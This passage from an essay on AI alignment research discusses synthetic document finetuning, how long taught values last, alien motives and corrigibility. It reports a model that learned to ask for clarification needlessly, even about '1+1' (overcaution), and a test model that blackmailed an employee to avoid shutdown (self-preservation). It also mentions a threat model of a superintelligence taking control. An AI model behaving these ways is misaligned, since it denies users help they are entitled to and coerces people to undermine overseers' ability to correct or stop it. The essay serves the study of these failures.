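Other results give reason not to rely on principles alone. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an informal attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash good traits. Training on example conversations helped on all four alignment tests. Training on documents about the traits helped on most of them, but was hard to get working at all. After early rounds of document training, the model could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

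To teach the model to use its initiative sensibly, the team wrote example conversations in which it asked for clarification when a request was vague. Asking was right in each of these examples, but the data contained too few situations in which asking was wrong, so the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". No single conversation revealed this kind of fault, so the team fixed it by searching the whole dataset for patterns.

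It is also unclear how long values taught through documents last. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits survived reinforcement learning and even combined well with it, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model that had learned compassion for animals from documents lost its advantage after 5,000 samples of unrelated fine-tuning. The second test is more relevant to building a machine that keeps a person's values while it learns new skills, and its result is discouraging.

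### How human the motives need to be

Models trained on human writing seem to represent character in fairly human terms, such as sarcasm, manipulation and empathy. Yudkowsky and others still expect current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. They think a superintelligent machine with such drives would take control and leave nothing that people value.

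After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed and when they asked what the models themselves believed. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. This is some evidence of strangeness, since people rarely have two sets of beliefs that depend on whether someone uses their name. But if such oddities count as evidence of alien motives, a model's ordinary decent behaviour should count as evidence against them. That behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because a machine with strange drives might behave just as well in familiar situations.

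A strange motive does serious harm only if it shows up in situations the machine actually meets, and in a dangerous form. An image classifier, for example, can mistake a panda for a gibbon because of changes too slight for a person to see, and still sort a zoo's photographs well. How likely serious harm is depends on the machine's job. A machine that ruled the world without supervision would need almost perfect values, and few of us would trust a human with that job either. But a machine might be safe even with quite odd motives if it follows instructions and accepts correction.

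Accepting correction can conflict with pursuing a goal. In one of the blackmail tests, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it could no longer do so if the company shut it down, and that this justified using an employee's affair against him. Human characters in many thrillers reason the same way. Human-like motives are therefore not enough for safety, and it is far from clear that they are necessary. It probably matters more which people the model resembles, and whether it still resembles them when it has more power than they ever had.

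### No reflective demonstrator and no answer key

None of these experiments copied a person who had reflected at length on her choices. The closest thing to reflection was the last step in producing Anthropic's advice dataset, in which Claude reread a finished conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its own answer. When the researchers left this step out, the trained model's rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the questions raised it only to 2%. Rewriting the answers made the demonstrations much better, as the Reflection premise would predict. But Claude was checking its answer against a document that other people had written, not reconsidering its own aims as the lawyer did in his year of doubt.

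The experiments also had no independent measure of anyone's true values. In most of them, another language model judged whether an answer was harmful or failed to meet a written standard. That works for blackmail, which nearly everyone condemns, but two people with very different values could both get a perfect score. It can't show whether a copy of the taxi driver would make the choice about working nights that she would endorse, because neither choice is misconduct.

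The cheese experiment came closest to having a known right answer, because the researchers had written down the value they wanted each model to learn. But neither value had produced the cheese preferences, so there was no fact about which explanation was right. A stricter test could have a demonstrator make many choices based on a hidden value. One learner would see only the choices, another would also see the demonstrator's reasons, and a third would infer a reward function. Researchers would then check how well all three matched the hidden value in situations the demonstrator never faced. They could do this now with a language model as the demonstrator. With a person, they would also have to wait for her to think about the new situations, then decide whether her answers were the truth about her values or only better evidence.
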